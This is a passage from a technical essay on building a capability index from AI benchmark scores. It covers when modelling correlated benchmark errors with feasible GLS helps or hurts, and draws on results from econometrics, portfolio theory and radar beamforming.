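Knowing the error correlations also does not make the estimate of a model's capability more accurate when all the benchmarks have the same ratio of loading to error standard deviation and every pair has the same error correlation. Equal variances, loadings and correlations are the simplest example. By symmetry, no benchmark should get more weight than the diagonal fit already gives it. With two benchmarks, only the ratios have to match, which is why the best estimate from A and B was a plain average. With three or more, unequal correlations can change the best weights, for instance when two of the benchmarks are near-duplicates.

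Correlated errors can greatly reduce the information in a set of benchmarks, even when knowing the correlations doesn't improve the capability estimate. Ten equally good benchmarks with errors correlated at 0.34 carry only as much information about capability as 2.5 independent ones. The uncertainty estimate from a full-covariance fit can correctly reflect that loss, but the fit can't recover any of the lost information.

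### Where the correlations help

**Missing scores** break the identical-predictors result, because the regressions no longer cover the same models. Suppose every model has a score on benchmark A but only some have one on benchmark B. A model that did better on A than its release date predicts would probably have done better on B too, and GLS uses this to adjust B's trend. With $\rho$ the error correlation, the gain for B's slope is

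$$G = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2+\rho^2\,S_{\text{both}}/S_{\text{all}}}$$

where $S_{\text{all}}$ is the sum of squared deviations of release date from its mean over all the models, and $S_{\text{both}}$ is the same sum over the models with both scores. After removing release date, Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.71 between benchmarks. With that value and an $S_{\text{both}}$ a quarter of $S_{\text{all}}$, $G$ is about 1.6. The gain is largest for a new benchmark that has been run only on models from the last few months, and A's own trend gains nothing. All this assumes that the gaps don't depend on the missing scores themselves. If labs withhold poor results on B, the adjusted trend can still be wrong.

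**Different predictors** can help in the same way. An analyst might regress one benchmark on release date and another on log compute. If the two predictors have a correlation of $r$ across the models, the gain for either slope is

$$G = \frac{1-r^2\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

This is the two-benchmark formula with $r$ in place of $k$. Newer models tend to use more compute, so $r$ will usually be high. At $r$ = 0.9 and $\rho$ = 0.6, $G$ is 1.11, against 1.56 for unrelated predictors. Where one benchmark's predictors are a subset of another's, only the benchmark with the longer list gains. These gains also depend on leaving out the right predictors. If release date affects the second benchmark, leaving it out can bias both slopes under SUR, because the system passes errors from one equation to the other.

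**A capability shared by all the benchmarks** is the most relevant case for an index. *Systems of Regression Equations* warns that the identical-predictors result fails if the analyst places any restriction on the coefficients. A capability index restricts them by assuming that one rise in capability explains the rise in every benchmark, in proportion to the loadings. The separate slopes become a single slope, and the analyst has to decide how to weight the evidence for it. The best weights are again proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\lambda$. But if real differences between models around the trend have a variance of 4, the $G$ of 1.20 for the precise and noisy benchmarks shrinks to 5.184/4.985, or 1.04, for the slope of the trend.

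In *Statistical Inferences Using Large Estimated Covariances for Panel Data and Factor Models*, Bai and Liao (2013) proved that the inverse error covariance is also the best weight in large samples when the shared factors are unobserved. They applied this weighting to divorce rates in US states from 1956 to 1985 and found an average efficiency gain of 46% in the estimated effects of divorce-law reform. Their comparison method ignores unequal error variances as well as correlations, so a diagonal fit, which models only the variances, would have captured some of the gain.

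**Predictions of a missing score** improve even where estimates of the regression coefficients do not. If a model's capability is known and it has a score on benchmark A, the best prediction of its error on benchmark B is its error on A multiplied by the covariance of the two errors and divided by A's error variance. Here the multiplier is 6/20 = 0.3. Model W scored 6 points above expectation on A, so its predicted score on B rises by 1.8 points, from 20 to 21.8, and its actual score was 21. Model X's prediction rises by 0.6 points, to 25.6, and its actual score was 28. Over the four models, the average squared prediction error falls from 5 to 3.2, a reduction of 36%, which is the square of the correlation of 0.6. An analyst could use such a prediction to help decide whether to run an expensive benchmark, and it requires only the covariance of the two benchmarks' errors and the error variance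 of the benchmark already run.

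## What it costs to estimate the correlations

An analyst who has to estimate $\Sigma$ loses some of the gain from knowing it, and can easily lose more than the entire gain. The loss has an exact formula when the errors are normally distributed, the analyst knows the loadings and intercepts, and every model has a score on all $p$ benchmarks. The formula also assumes that the analyst estimates $\Sigma$ from $\nu$ independent sets of errors, none of which comes from the model whose capability is being estimated. The number $\nu$, the residual degrees of freedom, is the number of models minus the number of parameters fitted per benchmark.

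Weighting scores by the inverse of this estimated matrix, instead of the true one, multiplies the expected variance of the capability estimate by

$$\frac{\nu-1}{\nu-p}$$

### Weights as regression coefficients

The formula is easiest to understand after rescaling the scores. Subtracting the intercept from each score and dividing by the loading turns benchmark $b$ into a reading $z_b = \theta + u_b$, which is the model's capability plus an error. Any weighted average of the readings can be written as

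$$\hat\theta = z_1 - \sum_{b=2}^{p} w_b\,(z_1 - z_b)$$

Capability cancels out of each difference $z_1 - z_b$, leaving $u_1 - u_b$. The estimate is the first reading, $z_1$, minus a guess at its error, $u_1$, based on these differences. The best weights for the differences are the coefficients from regressing $u_1$ on all $p-1$ of them. The residual variance is $V = 1/(\lambda'\Sigma^{-1}\lambda)$, which is the variance of GLS with $\Sigma$ known.

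Plugging in an estimated $\Sigma$ is equivalent to fitting this regression by ordinary least squares on $\nu$ observations. The fitted coefficients predict new cases less well than the true ones would. With $p-1$ coefficients and normally distributed errors, the average squared error rises by $V(p-1)/(\nu-p)$, from $V$ to $V(\nu-1)/(\nu-p)$.

Investors have the same problem when they look for the mix of assets whose return varies least. The assets' shares of the portfolio add up to 1, like the weights on the readings, and investors have to estimate the covariances from past returns. *Estimating the global Minimum Variance Portfolio* (Kempf and Memmel, 2006) derives the distribution of the estimated shares. *Dominating Estimators for the Global Minimum Variance Portfolio* (Frahm and Memmel, 2008) restates the result as an extra variance of $(d-1)/(n-d-1)$ for $d$ assets and $n$ periods. This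 is the same formula with $\nu = n-1$, because estimating the average returns uses up one degree of freedom. With 50 assets and 100 months of returns, the extra variance is 100%.

| Benchmarks | ν = 15 | ν = 30 | ν = 60 | ν = 100 | ν = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 1.45 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 20 | no inverse | 2.90 | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
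| 38 | no inverse | no inverse | 2.68 | 1.60 | 1.23 |

The accuracy lost by estimating the correlations depends mainly on the ratio of $\nu$ to $p$, so a bigger table doesn't help if the number of benchmarks grows as fast as the number of models. Bodnar, Parolya and Thorsén (2021) studied the same situation for portfolios, where the number of assets and the number of periods grow together.

These figures are averages over many possible estimates of $\Sigma$, but an analyst has only one. If that estimate is bad, the same bad weights apply to every model scored on those benchmarks.

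### How many models are enough

Full weighting beats diagonal weighting only if the efficiency gain $G$ is larger than $(\nu-1)/(\nu-p)$, which rearranges to

$$\nu > p + \frac{p-1}{G-1}$$

| Benchmarks | G = 1.05 | G = 1.2 | G = 1.5 | G = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 85 | 25 | 13 | 9 |
| 10 | 190 | 55 | 28 | 19 |
| 38 | 778 | 223 | 112 | 75 |

For the precise and noisy benchmarks with errors correlated at 0.6, $G$ was about 1.20, and seven degrees of freedom are enough for the full-covariance fit to match the diagonal fit. Another simple alternative is to use the precise benchmark alone, which gave a variance of 1, against 0.985 for GLS. The full-covariance fit needs more than 66 degrees of freedom to beat this alternative.

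The break-even counts assume independent models. By the earlier formula for models from the same lab, twenty models from four labs give as much information about an entry of $\Sigma$ as about seven independent models. The variance factor doesn't apply exactly to such data, but it would be hard to justify fitting a full covariance matrix for ten benchmarks to those twenty models.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the full-covariance fit, because it treats the error variances in the diagonal fit as known. In practice the analyst estimates them too. If the errors really are independent, this raises the variance of the capability estimate by a fraction of roughly

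$$\frac{2}{\nu}\left(1-\sum_b w_b^2\right)$$

where the $w_b$ are the correct weights. For ten equally good benchmarks and $\nu = 30$ the increase is about 6%, compared with 45% for estimating the whole matrix. It also stays below about $2/\nu$ however many benchmarks there are. Taylor (1978), in *The Heteroscedastic Linear Model*, reached a similar conclusion from exact results for regressions on two samples with different error variances. Estimating the variances was "surprisingly efficient" even in small samples. With this cost included, the break-even for ten benchmarks and a $G$ of 1.2 falls from 55 to somewhere around 47.

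### Why the inverse is fragile

An estimated covariance matrix can look reasonable entry by entry and still have a very inaccurate inverse. This happens because inverting the matrix replaces each eigenvalue, which is the variance of one combination of the errors, with its reciprocal. The combinations that seem to vary least therefore get the most weight.

If ten benchmarks have independent errors with variance 1, all ten eigenvalues of the true error covariance matrix are 1. But an estimate with 30 degrees of freedom typically has eigenvalues ranging from about 0.2 to 2.2. The smallest belongs to a combination of benchmarks whose errors happened to cancel in those 30 cases. Inverting the estimated matrix gives that combination between four and five times the weight it should have.

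When there are fewer degrees of freedom than benchmarks, the cancellation is exact. For any five models and six benchmarks, some combination of the six errors equals zero for all five models. Unless that combination also cancels capability, it appears to measure capability without error. The corresponding eigenvalue is zero, which has no reciprocal, so the weights are undefined.

### What missing scores add

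Real score tables are mostly empty, which makes things worse in two ways.

One problem is that complete rows, meaning models with scores on every benchmark in a set, run out quickly as the set grows. If the 2025 ECI scores were spread at random, two benchmarks would share about seven models, but three would share only about one. Estimating one model's capability requires only the part of $\Sigma$ that covers the benchmarks on which that model has scores, about seven on average. But with $G$ = 1.2, even seven benchmarks need more than 37 degrees of freedom, and any random set of seven would have far fewer than 37 models in common.

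An analyst can avoid this by estimating each covariance from whichever models have scores on both benchmarks, but each estimate is then noisy. A correlation of 0.34 estimated from seven models has a standard error of about a third, which is as large as the correlation itself.

The other problem is that covariances from different groups of models may contradict one another. Suppose three benchmarks have error variances of 1, and the pairwise estimates are correlations of 0.8 for A and B, 0.8 for B and C, and −0.2 for A and C. The implied variance of $e_A - e_B + e_C$ is

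$$3 + 2(-0.2) - 2(0.8) - 2(0.8) = -0.6$$

If A and B correlate at 0.8 and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.28. A lower estimate would give some weighted combinations of the three a negative variance, which is impossible. A fitting program that searches for the combination with the smallest variance will select one of these.

Maximum likelihood and Bayesian fits can use incomplete rows while keeping the correlation matrix valid, but they can't add information that the scores lack. If no model has been tested on both of two benchmarks, the fitted correlation between them depends on the prior or other assumptions, and on the limits set by their correlations with other benchmarks.

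### Small samples in seemingly unrelated regression

Since the 1960s, econometricians have studied the same trade-off in SUR, where each benchmark would be an equation and each model an observation. They call the version with an estimated $\Sigma$ "feasible GLS".

The smallest case has two equations with unrelated predictors. Arnold Zellner derived exact variances for it in 1963, as Freedman and Peters (1984), in *Bootstrapping a Regression Equation*, recount. The cost turns out to be the familiar factor with $p = 2$. Relative to a separate regression, the variance of each slope is

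$$(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\nu-1}{\nu-2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors and $\nu$ is the number of observations minus the predictors in both equations. (This assumes that the analyst estimates $\Sigma$ from regressions on both sets of predictors.) Feasible GLS wins if $\rho^2$ exceeds $1/(\nu-1)$. With $\nu = 10$, the correlation has to be stronger than a third. The possible loss is modest, at most 10% of the variance when $\nu = 12$.

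How well the correlations are estimated matters more when there are many equations. Tan and colleagues simulated systems of up to 400 equations with 200 observations each. Every equation had one predictor, drawn independently of the others, which favours SUR. The table gives the typical error in the slopes (the root mean square error times 100), averaged over 100 simulated datasets. The last column shows the results for the graphical lasso, a method that estimates the inverse of $\Sigma$ directly and sets many of its entries to zero.

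| Correlations between errors | Equations | Separate regressions | GLS with true Σ | Feasible GLS | Graphical lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 7.10 | 6.79 | 7.36 | 6.96 |
| Weak | 100 | 7.08 | 6.77 | 7.66 | 7.02 |
| Weak | 200 | 7.06 | 6.75 | 7.08 | 7.03 |
| Weak | 400 | 7.13 | 6.83 | undefined | 7.12 |
| Moderate | 50 | 10.34 | 7.17 | 7.91 | 7.90 |
| Moderate | 100 | 10.27 | 7.10 | 8.73 | 8.21 |
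| Moderate | 200 | 10.25 | 7.06 | 10.22 | 8.38 |
| Moderate | 400 | 10.37 | 7.14 | undefined | 8.68 |
| Strong | 50 | 12.13 | 7.05 | 8.11 | 7.59 |
| Strong | 100 | 12.19 | 7.11 | 9.34 | 7.91 |
| Strong | 200 | 12.22 | 7.05 | 12.17 | 8.11 |
| Strong | 400 | 12.39 | 7.16 | undefined | 8.58 |

In the weak design, each error has a correlation of 0.2 with its two neighbours and none with the rest. In the moderate design, the correlation between neighbours is about −0.44. In the strong design, after accounting for all the other errors, the correlation is −0.6 between neighbours and −0.3 between errors two places apart.

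When the correlations were weak, even GLS with the true $\Sigma$ improved on separate regressions by only about 4%, and feasible GLS was worse than separate regressions at every size. When the correlations were strong, feasible GLS did clearly better than separate regressions at 50 and 100 equations. This is consistent with the break-even rule, which at 50 equations requires about 75 degrees of freedom for the strong design ($G$ of nearly 3) and more than 500 for the weak design ($G$ of 1.09).

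However, the rule is too pessimistic for SUR in some cases. Tan and colleagues also tried a lattice design, in which each error is directly related to at most four others. For 100 equations the rule requires about 235 degrees of freedom, but with only 200 observations feasible GLS already had a lower error than separate regressions (8.48 versus 9.36). As the number of equations approaches the number of observations, the factor $(\nu-1)/(\nu-p)$ goes to infinity, but the error of feasible GLS in the simulations only returned to that of separate regressions.

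The difference arises because SUR estimates $\Sigma$ from the residuals of the same regressions it then refits. When that estimate is nearly singular, almost any change in the coefficients greatly increases the weighted sum of squares, so the final step hardly changes them. SUR therefore degrades less than a capability estimate whose weights come from a separate set of errors, although its gain still disappears.

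Tan and colleagues also used smaller samples. These are their results with 50 observations, which is closer to the number of models an AI benchmark might have.

| Correlations between errors | Equations | Separate regressions | GLS with true Σ | Feasible GLS | Graphical lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 13.69 | 13.51 | 14.35 | 14.09 |
| Weak | 25 | 14.08 | 13.61 | 15.20 | 14.26 |
| Weak | 50 | 14.34 | 13.77 | 14.47 | 14.61 |
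| Weak | 100 | 14.40 | 13.79 | undefined | 14.56 |
| Strong | 5 | 19.35 | 14.09 | 14.53 | 14.95 |
| Strong | 25 | 23.25 | 14.23 | 18.29 | 17.29 |
| Strong | 50 | 24.29 | 14.62 | 24.00 | 18.78 |
| Strong | 100 | 24.90 | 14.54 | undefined | 20.16 |

When errors were weakly correlated, feasible GLS did worse than ignoring the correlations, even with only five equations and ten times as many observations. The graphical lasso also did worse, at every size tested. When the correlations were strong, the graphical lasso kept much of the gain from modelling them, even with twice as many equations as observations.

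That success is less general than it looks, because most entries of the true inverse in the strong and lattice designs are exactly zero, as the graphical lasso assumes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to test this assumption. Their theorem shows that the method matches GLS with the true $\Sigma$ in the limit if the number of observations grows faster than the number of equations, so it doesn't cover systems with more equations than observations. The evidence for those systems comes from the simulations.

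In *What to Do (and Not to Do) with Time-Series Cross-Section Data*, the political scientists Beck and Katz (1995) compared feasible GLS with ordinary least squares on simulated panels of countries over time. Their setup is closer to a capability index because all the equations share one slope. For 15 countries and 30 years, ordinary least squares was 11% more accurate when the errors were independent and 1% more accurate when their correlation was 0.25. Feasible GLS was more accurate at 0.5 and much more accurate at 0.75. With only 15 years, the two methods were within 2% of each other in accuracy at every correlation.

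In *Another Look at What to Do with Time-Series Cross-Section Data*, Chen, Lin and Reed objected that these simulations were unlike real panels. They based their own on income and tax data from US states, and found that giving up feasible GLS can make estimates much less efficient.

Neither result applies directly to trends in benchmark scores. In Beck and Katz's simulations, the predictor differed between countries in the same year, and feasible GLS uses those differences. A model's release date is the same on every benchmark, so the predictors are identical. With complete scores and separate slopes, estimating $\Sigma$ therefore does not change the slope estimates. With a shared slope, it affects only how much weight each benchmark gets.

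### Standard errors that are too small

Feasible GLS also makes its estimates look more precise than they are. The usual formula for its standard errors treats the estimated $\Sigma$ as if it were the true one. In the clean case with known loadings, the distributions that Frahm and Memmel give lead to an exact figure for the resulting error. The reported variance averages only $(\nu-p+1)/\nu$ of the variance of GLS with $\Sigma$ known, while the actual variance is larger than that of GLS. For ten benchmarks:

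| ν | Reported variance (true-Σ GLS = 1) | Actual variance (true-Σ GLS = 1) | Actual divided by reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.40 | 2.80 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

The reason is the same as for the bad weights. The fit chooses the combination of benchmarks that varied least in the data, and then reports how little it varied. Here the analyst can remove the bias by multiplying the reported variance by the ratio in the last column, which is

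$$\frac{\nu(\nu-1)}{(\nu-p)(\nu-p+1)}$$

For more complicated models there is usually no such formula. Freedman and Peters proved that when errors are normally distributed and the equations' coefficients are subject to shared restrictions, the actual variance exceeds the variance with $\Sigma$ known, which exceeds the average reported variance. In Zellner's two-equation case, the reported variance is too low by a fraction $(k_1+k_2+2)/T$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of predictors and $T$ is the number of observations. With one predictor per equation and 20 observations, it is 20% too low.

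Freedman and Peters found much larger errors in an equation that the US Department of Energy used to forecast industrial energy demand. The department had 180 observations, covering ten regions over 18 years, from which to estimate ten regional intercepts, five shared coefficients and the 55 distinct entries of a covariance matrix. Freedman and Peters resampled the fitted equation's residuals to generate 100 artificial datasets whose true coefficients they knew, then refitted the equation to each. The estimated effect of fuel prices had a standard deviation of 0.028 across the datasets, but the usual formula gave a typical standard error of 0.011. Overall, the formula's standard errors were too small by factors of 1.5 to 3.

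They also tried an ordinary SUR, with separate coefficients for each region and no dependence on the previous year's demand. The reported standard errors were 52% to 83% of the true ones. A correction from the econometrics literature raised this only to 64% to 98%. Surprisingly, the bias got worse in some related simulations when they made the errors independent.

Beck and Katz measured the same problem with independent errors, where there are no correlations for a full-covariance fit to capture. They ran 1,000 simulations for each panel size.

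| Countries | Years | True standard deviation divided by reported standard error | How often a "95%" interval held the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 10 | 20 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 10 | 40 | 1.3 | 87% |
| 15 | 30 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 20 | 20 | 6.3 | 21% |
| 20 | 40 | 1.5 | 81% |

As a quick guide to the danger, Beck and Katz divided the number of observations by the number of covariances to estimate. This ratio is about $2T/N$ for $N$ countries and $T$ years, and they considered even six worryingly low. For a full covariance matrix fitted to the 2025 ECI data, the ratio is about 1.8.

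Beck and Katz then reanalysed a published study of welfare spending in 18 countries over 23 years. Under feasible GLS, the estimated effect of voter turnout was 7.6 standard errors from zero. When they used ordinary least squares instead, with standard errors that allow for correlations between countries, it was 1.6 standard errors from zero.

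## What changes when capability is unobserved and signals are weak

The factor $(\nu-1)/(\nu-p)$ assumes that the analyst can see the errors in other models' scores. This is nearly true in a trend regression, because release dates are known and the residuals approximate the errors. But an analyst building a capability index cannot observe capability and has only scores, which combine capability and error.

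### Splitting the covariance of the scores

With $\tau^2$ for the variance of capability across models, the earlier formula for the covariance between scores becomes, in matrix form,

$$\Psi = \tau^2\lambda\lambda' + \Sigma$$

The scores provide direct evidence only about $\Psi$. With 38 benchmarks, $\Psi$ has 741 distinct entries, which give 741 equations. $\Sigma$ also has 741 unknown entries, and the loadings add 38 more unknowns, even after the analyst sets $\tau^2$ to 1 to fix the scale. Many combinations of loadings and error covariances therefore fit the scores equally well, no matter how many models are tested.

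Knowing the loadings still leaves one unknown too many. Take benchmarks A and B again, with loadings of 10 and 5, and suppose capability has a variance of 1 in a large population of models. The scores on A then have a variance of 100 + 20 = 120, those on B a variance of 25 + 5 = 30, and their covariance is 50 + 6 = 56. Every row of this table gives exactly those three numbers:

| Variance of capability | Error variance on A | Error variance on B | Error correlation | Standard deviation of the error in estimated capability |
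|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 7.5 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.10 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 1.12 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

The rows differ only in how much of the shared movement they attribute to capability. No analysis of the scores can distinguish capability from an error whose size on every benchmark is proportional to that benchmark's loading. The multiple-choice effect described earlier would be such an error if it varied in this way.

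The best weights are the same in every row, though. Because capability enters $\Psi$ only through the loadings,

$$\Psi^{-1}\lambda = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\lambda}{1+\tau^2\,\lambda'\Sigma^{-1}\lambda}$$

so the inverse of the score covariance gives the same weights as the inverse of the error covariance, up to a constant. An analyst who knows the loadings can therefore find the best capability estimate without separating capability from error, but can't tell from the scores how accurate it is.

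If the loadings are also unknown, the analyst has to make an assumption about $\Sigma$, usually that all errors are independent. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption for 12 benchmarks and uses several distinct skills to explain the correlations that a single capability would leave unexplained. The model still needs further constraints, such as anchor benchmarks that each measure only one skill.

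Assuming that only some of the errors are independent can be enough. Williams (2018), in *Identification of the Linear Factor Model*, shows that four benchmarks with one common factor can support one free error correlation. If the errors on benchmarks 1 and 2 are correlated and all the others are independent, then

$$\Sigma_{12} = \Psi_{12} - \frac{\Psi_{13}\Psi_{24}}{\Psi_{34}}$$

The fraction is the part of the covariance that comes from capability. The rough guess of 0.34 comes from applying this formula to Epoch AI's median correlations, so it depends on the assumption that errors in different categories are independent. When no model has scores on both benchmarks 1 and 2, we can still compute the fraction, but any correlation between the two benchmarks' errors remains unknown.

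Whether the loadings can be determined also depends on which errors the analyst lets correlate. Four benchmarks give ten variances and covariances, which matches the number of unknowns in a model with four loadings, four error variances and two error covariances. But if the errors are allowed to correlate between benchmarks 1 and 2 and between benchmarks 3 and 4, the loadings can't be determined. Doubling the loadings of 1 and 2 while halving those of 3 and 4 leaves the other four covariances between benchmarks unchanged, and the error variances and covariances can adjust to fit the rest. If the correlated errors are instead between 1 and 2 and between 1 and 3, the loadings can be determined.

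The error structure can be drawn as a graph in which each benchmark is a point and a line joins any two benchmarks whose errors are independent. For a single factor with no zero loadings, the scores determine the loadings (up to sign) if every connected part of the graph contains a closed loop with an odd number of lines. *On the Identification of a Single-Factor Model with Correlated Residuals* (2000) gives a similar condition for errors described by zeros in the inverse of $\Sigma$, and *On identification of multi-factor models with correlated residuals* (Grzebyk, 2004) uses odd loops for models with several factors.

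Economists with hundreds of data series can instead use principal components to separate common factors from correlated errors. Fan, Liao and Mincheva (2012), in *Large Covariance Estimation by Thresholding Principal Orthogonal Complements*, assume that the common factors affect a substantial share of the series and that each error is correlated with only a few others. Under these assumptions, the factors' part of the covariance outgrows the errors' part as the number of series grows without limit, so the first principal components capture the factors.

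This works less well with fewer benchmarks. Suppose all loadings are 1, capability and every error have a variance of 1, and exactly five benchmarks share a skill that gives their errors a correlation of 0.34. With ten benchmarks in total, the first component overstates the loadings of those five by about 15% relative to the rest, even if unlimited models have been tested. With 40 benchmarks, the excess is about 3.5%.

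### The cost of learning weights from scores

Suppose the loadings are known and the analyst computes the weights from the inverse covariance of other models' scores. When the errors were visible, the analyst found the weights by regressing the first reading's error, $u_1$, on the differences $z_1 - z_b$. Now the analyst can only regress the reading itself, $z_1 = \theta + u_1$, on those differences, and the reading also includes capability, $\theta$.

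The correct coefficients don't change, because capability cancels out of the differences and is unrelated to the errors. But capability acts as extra noise in the regression and raises its residual variance from $v$ to $\tau^2+v$, where $v = 1/(\lambda'\Sigma^{-1}\lambda)$ is the best attainable error variance. The penalty for estimating $p-1$ coefficients is proportional to that residual variance. If capability and errors are normally distributed and every model has complete scores, the expected error variance for a new model is

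$$v + (\tau^2+v)\,\frac{p-1}{\nu-p}$$

Here $\nu$ is the number of models minus one, because the analyst has to estimate each benchmark's mean score.

For ten benchmarks with $\nu = 30$ and $\tau^2 = v = 1$, the result is 1 + 2 × 9/20 = 1.9. With visible errors it was 1.45. A diagonal fit with an efficiency gain $G$ of 1.2 left unexploited has an error variance of 1.2. Writing the signal ratio as $s = \tau^2/v$, full weighting beats diagonal weighting only if

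$$\nu > p + (1+s)\,\frac{p-1}{G-1}$$

which is 100 in this example, compared with 55 when the errors are visible. The next table gives the break-even values for $G$ = 1.2.

| Benchmarks | Errors visible | s = 1 | s = 4 | s = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 12 | 27 | 77 |
| 5 | 25 | 45 | 105 | 305 |
| 10 | 55 | 100 | 235 | 685 |
| 38 | 223 | 408 | 963 | 2,813 |

The extra loss comes from chance correlations between capability and errors. In any small sample, the more capable models will happen to do relatively better on some benchmarks than on others. The fit selects the combination of readings that varies least, so these chance differences cause it to cancel some of the real variation in capability.

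In the four-model example, A and B correctly get equal weights when all four models are included. Dropping model W leaves X, Y and Z, with true capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. Their readings are 1.2, 1.4 and 2.8 on A, and 1.6, 1.8 and 2.4 on B. The combination with the smallest variance now puts a weight of −0.875 on A and 1.875 on B. Its capability estimates are 1.95, 2.15 and 2.05, which removes almost all the differences between the models. A plain average gives 1.4, 1.6 and 2.6, which at least puts them in the right order.

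This example scores the same models that supplied the weights, whereas the formula is for a new model. The fit here cancels, on average, a fraction $(p-1)/\nu$ of the variance of capability, which is 30% for ten benchmarks and $\nu = 30$. The estimates are then too close together, so error variance is a misleading measure of their quality. The squared correlation between estimated and true capability is a better measure. With $s = 1$ and $G = 1.2$, this squared correlation is about 0.35 for full weighting and 0.45 for diagonal weighting. The break-even is 99, almost the same as for a new model.

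Subtracting an estimate of capability from the readings doesn't avoid the problem. The average reading, for example, contains the average error, so subtracting it removes the information about how that error is related to the differences between benchmarks. Subtracting the capability predicted from release date or training compute does help, because neither contains benchmark errors. The $\tau^2$ in the formula is then only the variance of capability around that prediction.

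### The same problem in radar

Engineers who design radar and sonar receivers have studied this calculation for half a century. An array of sensors picks up a signal from a known direction along with interference, and the receiver weights the sensors using the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix. The sensors correspond to benchmarks, the signal to capability, and the signal's known pattern across the sensors to the loadings. Each recorded sample contains one measurement per sensor and corresponds to one AI model.

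*Rapid Convergence Rate in Adaptive Arrays* (Reed, Mallett and Brennan, 1974) works out how quickly such weights improve when the samples contain only noise. A rule of thumb from this theory is that about two samples per sensor are enough to keep half of the best attainable signal-to-noise ratio.

*A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis* (Besson, 2021) gives the exact distributions with and without the signal in the samples. The signal's presence multiplies the excess error by $1+s$, where $s$ is the best attainable signal-to-noise ratio. The benchmark formula gives the same factor, since $(\tau^2+v)/v = 1+s$. (Radar data are complex numbers, so the rest of the formula differs slightly.) In Besson's example of 16 sensors and 32 samples, including a signal with $s = 10$ raises the average excess error from about 0.9 times the best attainable error variance to nearly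 10 times.

*Adaptive convergence of linearly constrained beamformers based on the sample covariance matrix* (Van Veen, 1991) found that the extra error caused by the signal is proportional to the signal's power and the number of free weights, and inversely proportional to the number of samples. This agrees with the fraction $(p-1)/\nu$ of capability that the fit cancels when it scores the sample it was fitted to. In the simulations of *Robust Adaptive Beamforming Based on Steering Vector Estimation via Semidefinite Programming Relaxation* (2010), a signal in the samples was a problem even when the signal's direction was known exactly.

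A radar operator can often collect samples while no target is present. Benchmarks have no equivalent, because every AI model has some capability. The closest thing is a group of models that are about equally capable.

A better way of estimating the weights would not remove the basic loss either. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Beamforming Under Finite Training* (Cheng, Chen and Song, 2026) proves that if the samples are signal-free and the covariance matrix could be anything, no rule for choosing weights can guarantee an average loss below about $(N-1)/n$ for $N$ sensors and $n$ samples, when $n$ is large. The limit is lower only if the engineer can assume some structure, such as a small number of interfering sources.

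Errors in the assumed loadings can also distort the weights. Boroson (1980), in *Sample Size Considerations for Adaptive Arrays*, showed that a receiver needs more samples if they contain the signal or if the signal's direction is not known exactly. When both are true, the weights can be poor even with unlimited samples. Suppose two benchmarks have independent errors with variance 1 and true loadings of 1 and 0.8, but the analyst assumes that both loadings are 1. If capability has a variance of 10, the inverse score covariance gives weights of −0.25 and 1.25. After rescaling, the error variance of the capability estimate is 2.89, compared with 0.62 for a plain average. This happens because the difference between the two scores contains a little capability, which the fit uses to cancel capability elsewhere in the estimate. Weights based on the error covariance would not cancel capability in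 this way.

### Three things "weak signal" can mean

Whether a weak signal favours or hurts a full-covariance fit depends on what is weak.

**Weak correlations between errors** leave little to gain from full weighting. With ten benchmarks, $s = 1$ and $G = 1.05$, full weighting needs 370 degrees of freedom to break even.

A small spread of capability makes the weights easier to learn, as long as the loadings are known. This goes against the usual intuition that a weak signal calls for a simpler method. As $\tau^2$ shrinks, the scores become almost pure error, and learning the weights becomes nearly as easy as if the errors were visible. In the ten-benchmark example with $G = 1.2$, the break-even falls from 235 at $s = 4$ to 100 at $s = 1$ and 55 near zero. The models become harder to rank whichever method is used, because even the best possible estimate has a squared correlation of only $s/(1+s)$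 with true capability.

This conclusion reverses when the loadings have to be estimated. The analyst estimates a loading from how scores change with capability, so if capability hardly varies across the tested models, the scores contain little information about the loadings.

### When the common factor disappears

The size of this effect is known for a simple case, in which the errors are independent with equal variances and the analyst takes the first principal component of the scores as the estimate of the loadings. In large samples, the component is informative only if

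$$s > \sqrt{p/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of models. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, derives this threshold and a formula for how close the estimated loadings are to the true ones. Closeness here means the squared cosine of the angle between the two sets of loadings, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Above the threshold it is

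$$\cos^2 = \frac{ns^2/p - 1}{ns^2/p + s}$$

and below the threshold it is zero. The table applies the formula to ten benchmarks.

| Models | Threshold for s | s = 0.7 | s = 1 | s = 4 | s = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the analyst weights new scores by the estimated loadings, the error variance of the resulting capability estimate is the lowest attainable variance divided by the squared cosine. With 20 models and $s = 1$, it is three times the lowest attainable variance.

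Equal weights are hard to beat in such cases. If the loadings have a standard deviation half as large as their mean, equal weights have a squared cosine of 0.8 with the true loadings. With ten benchmarks and 20 models, estimated loadings do better only if $s$ is above about 2.9.

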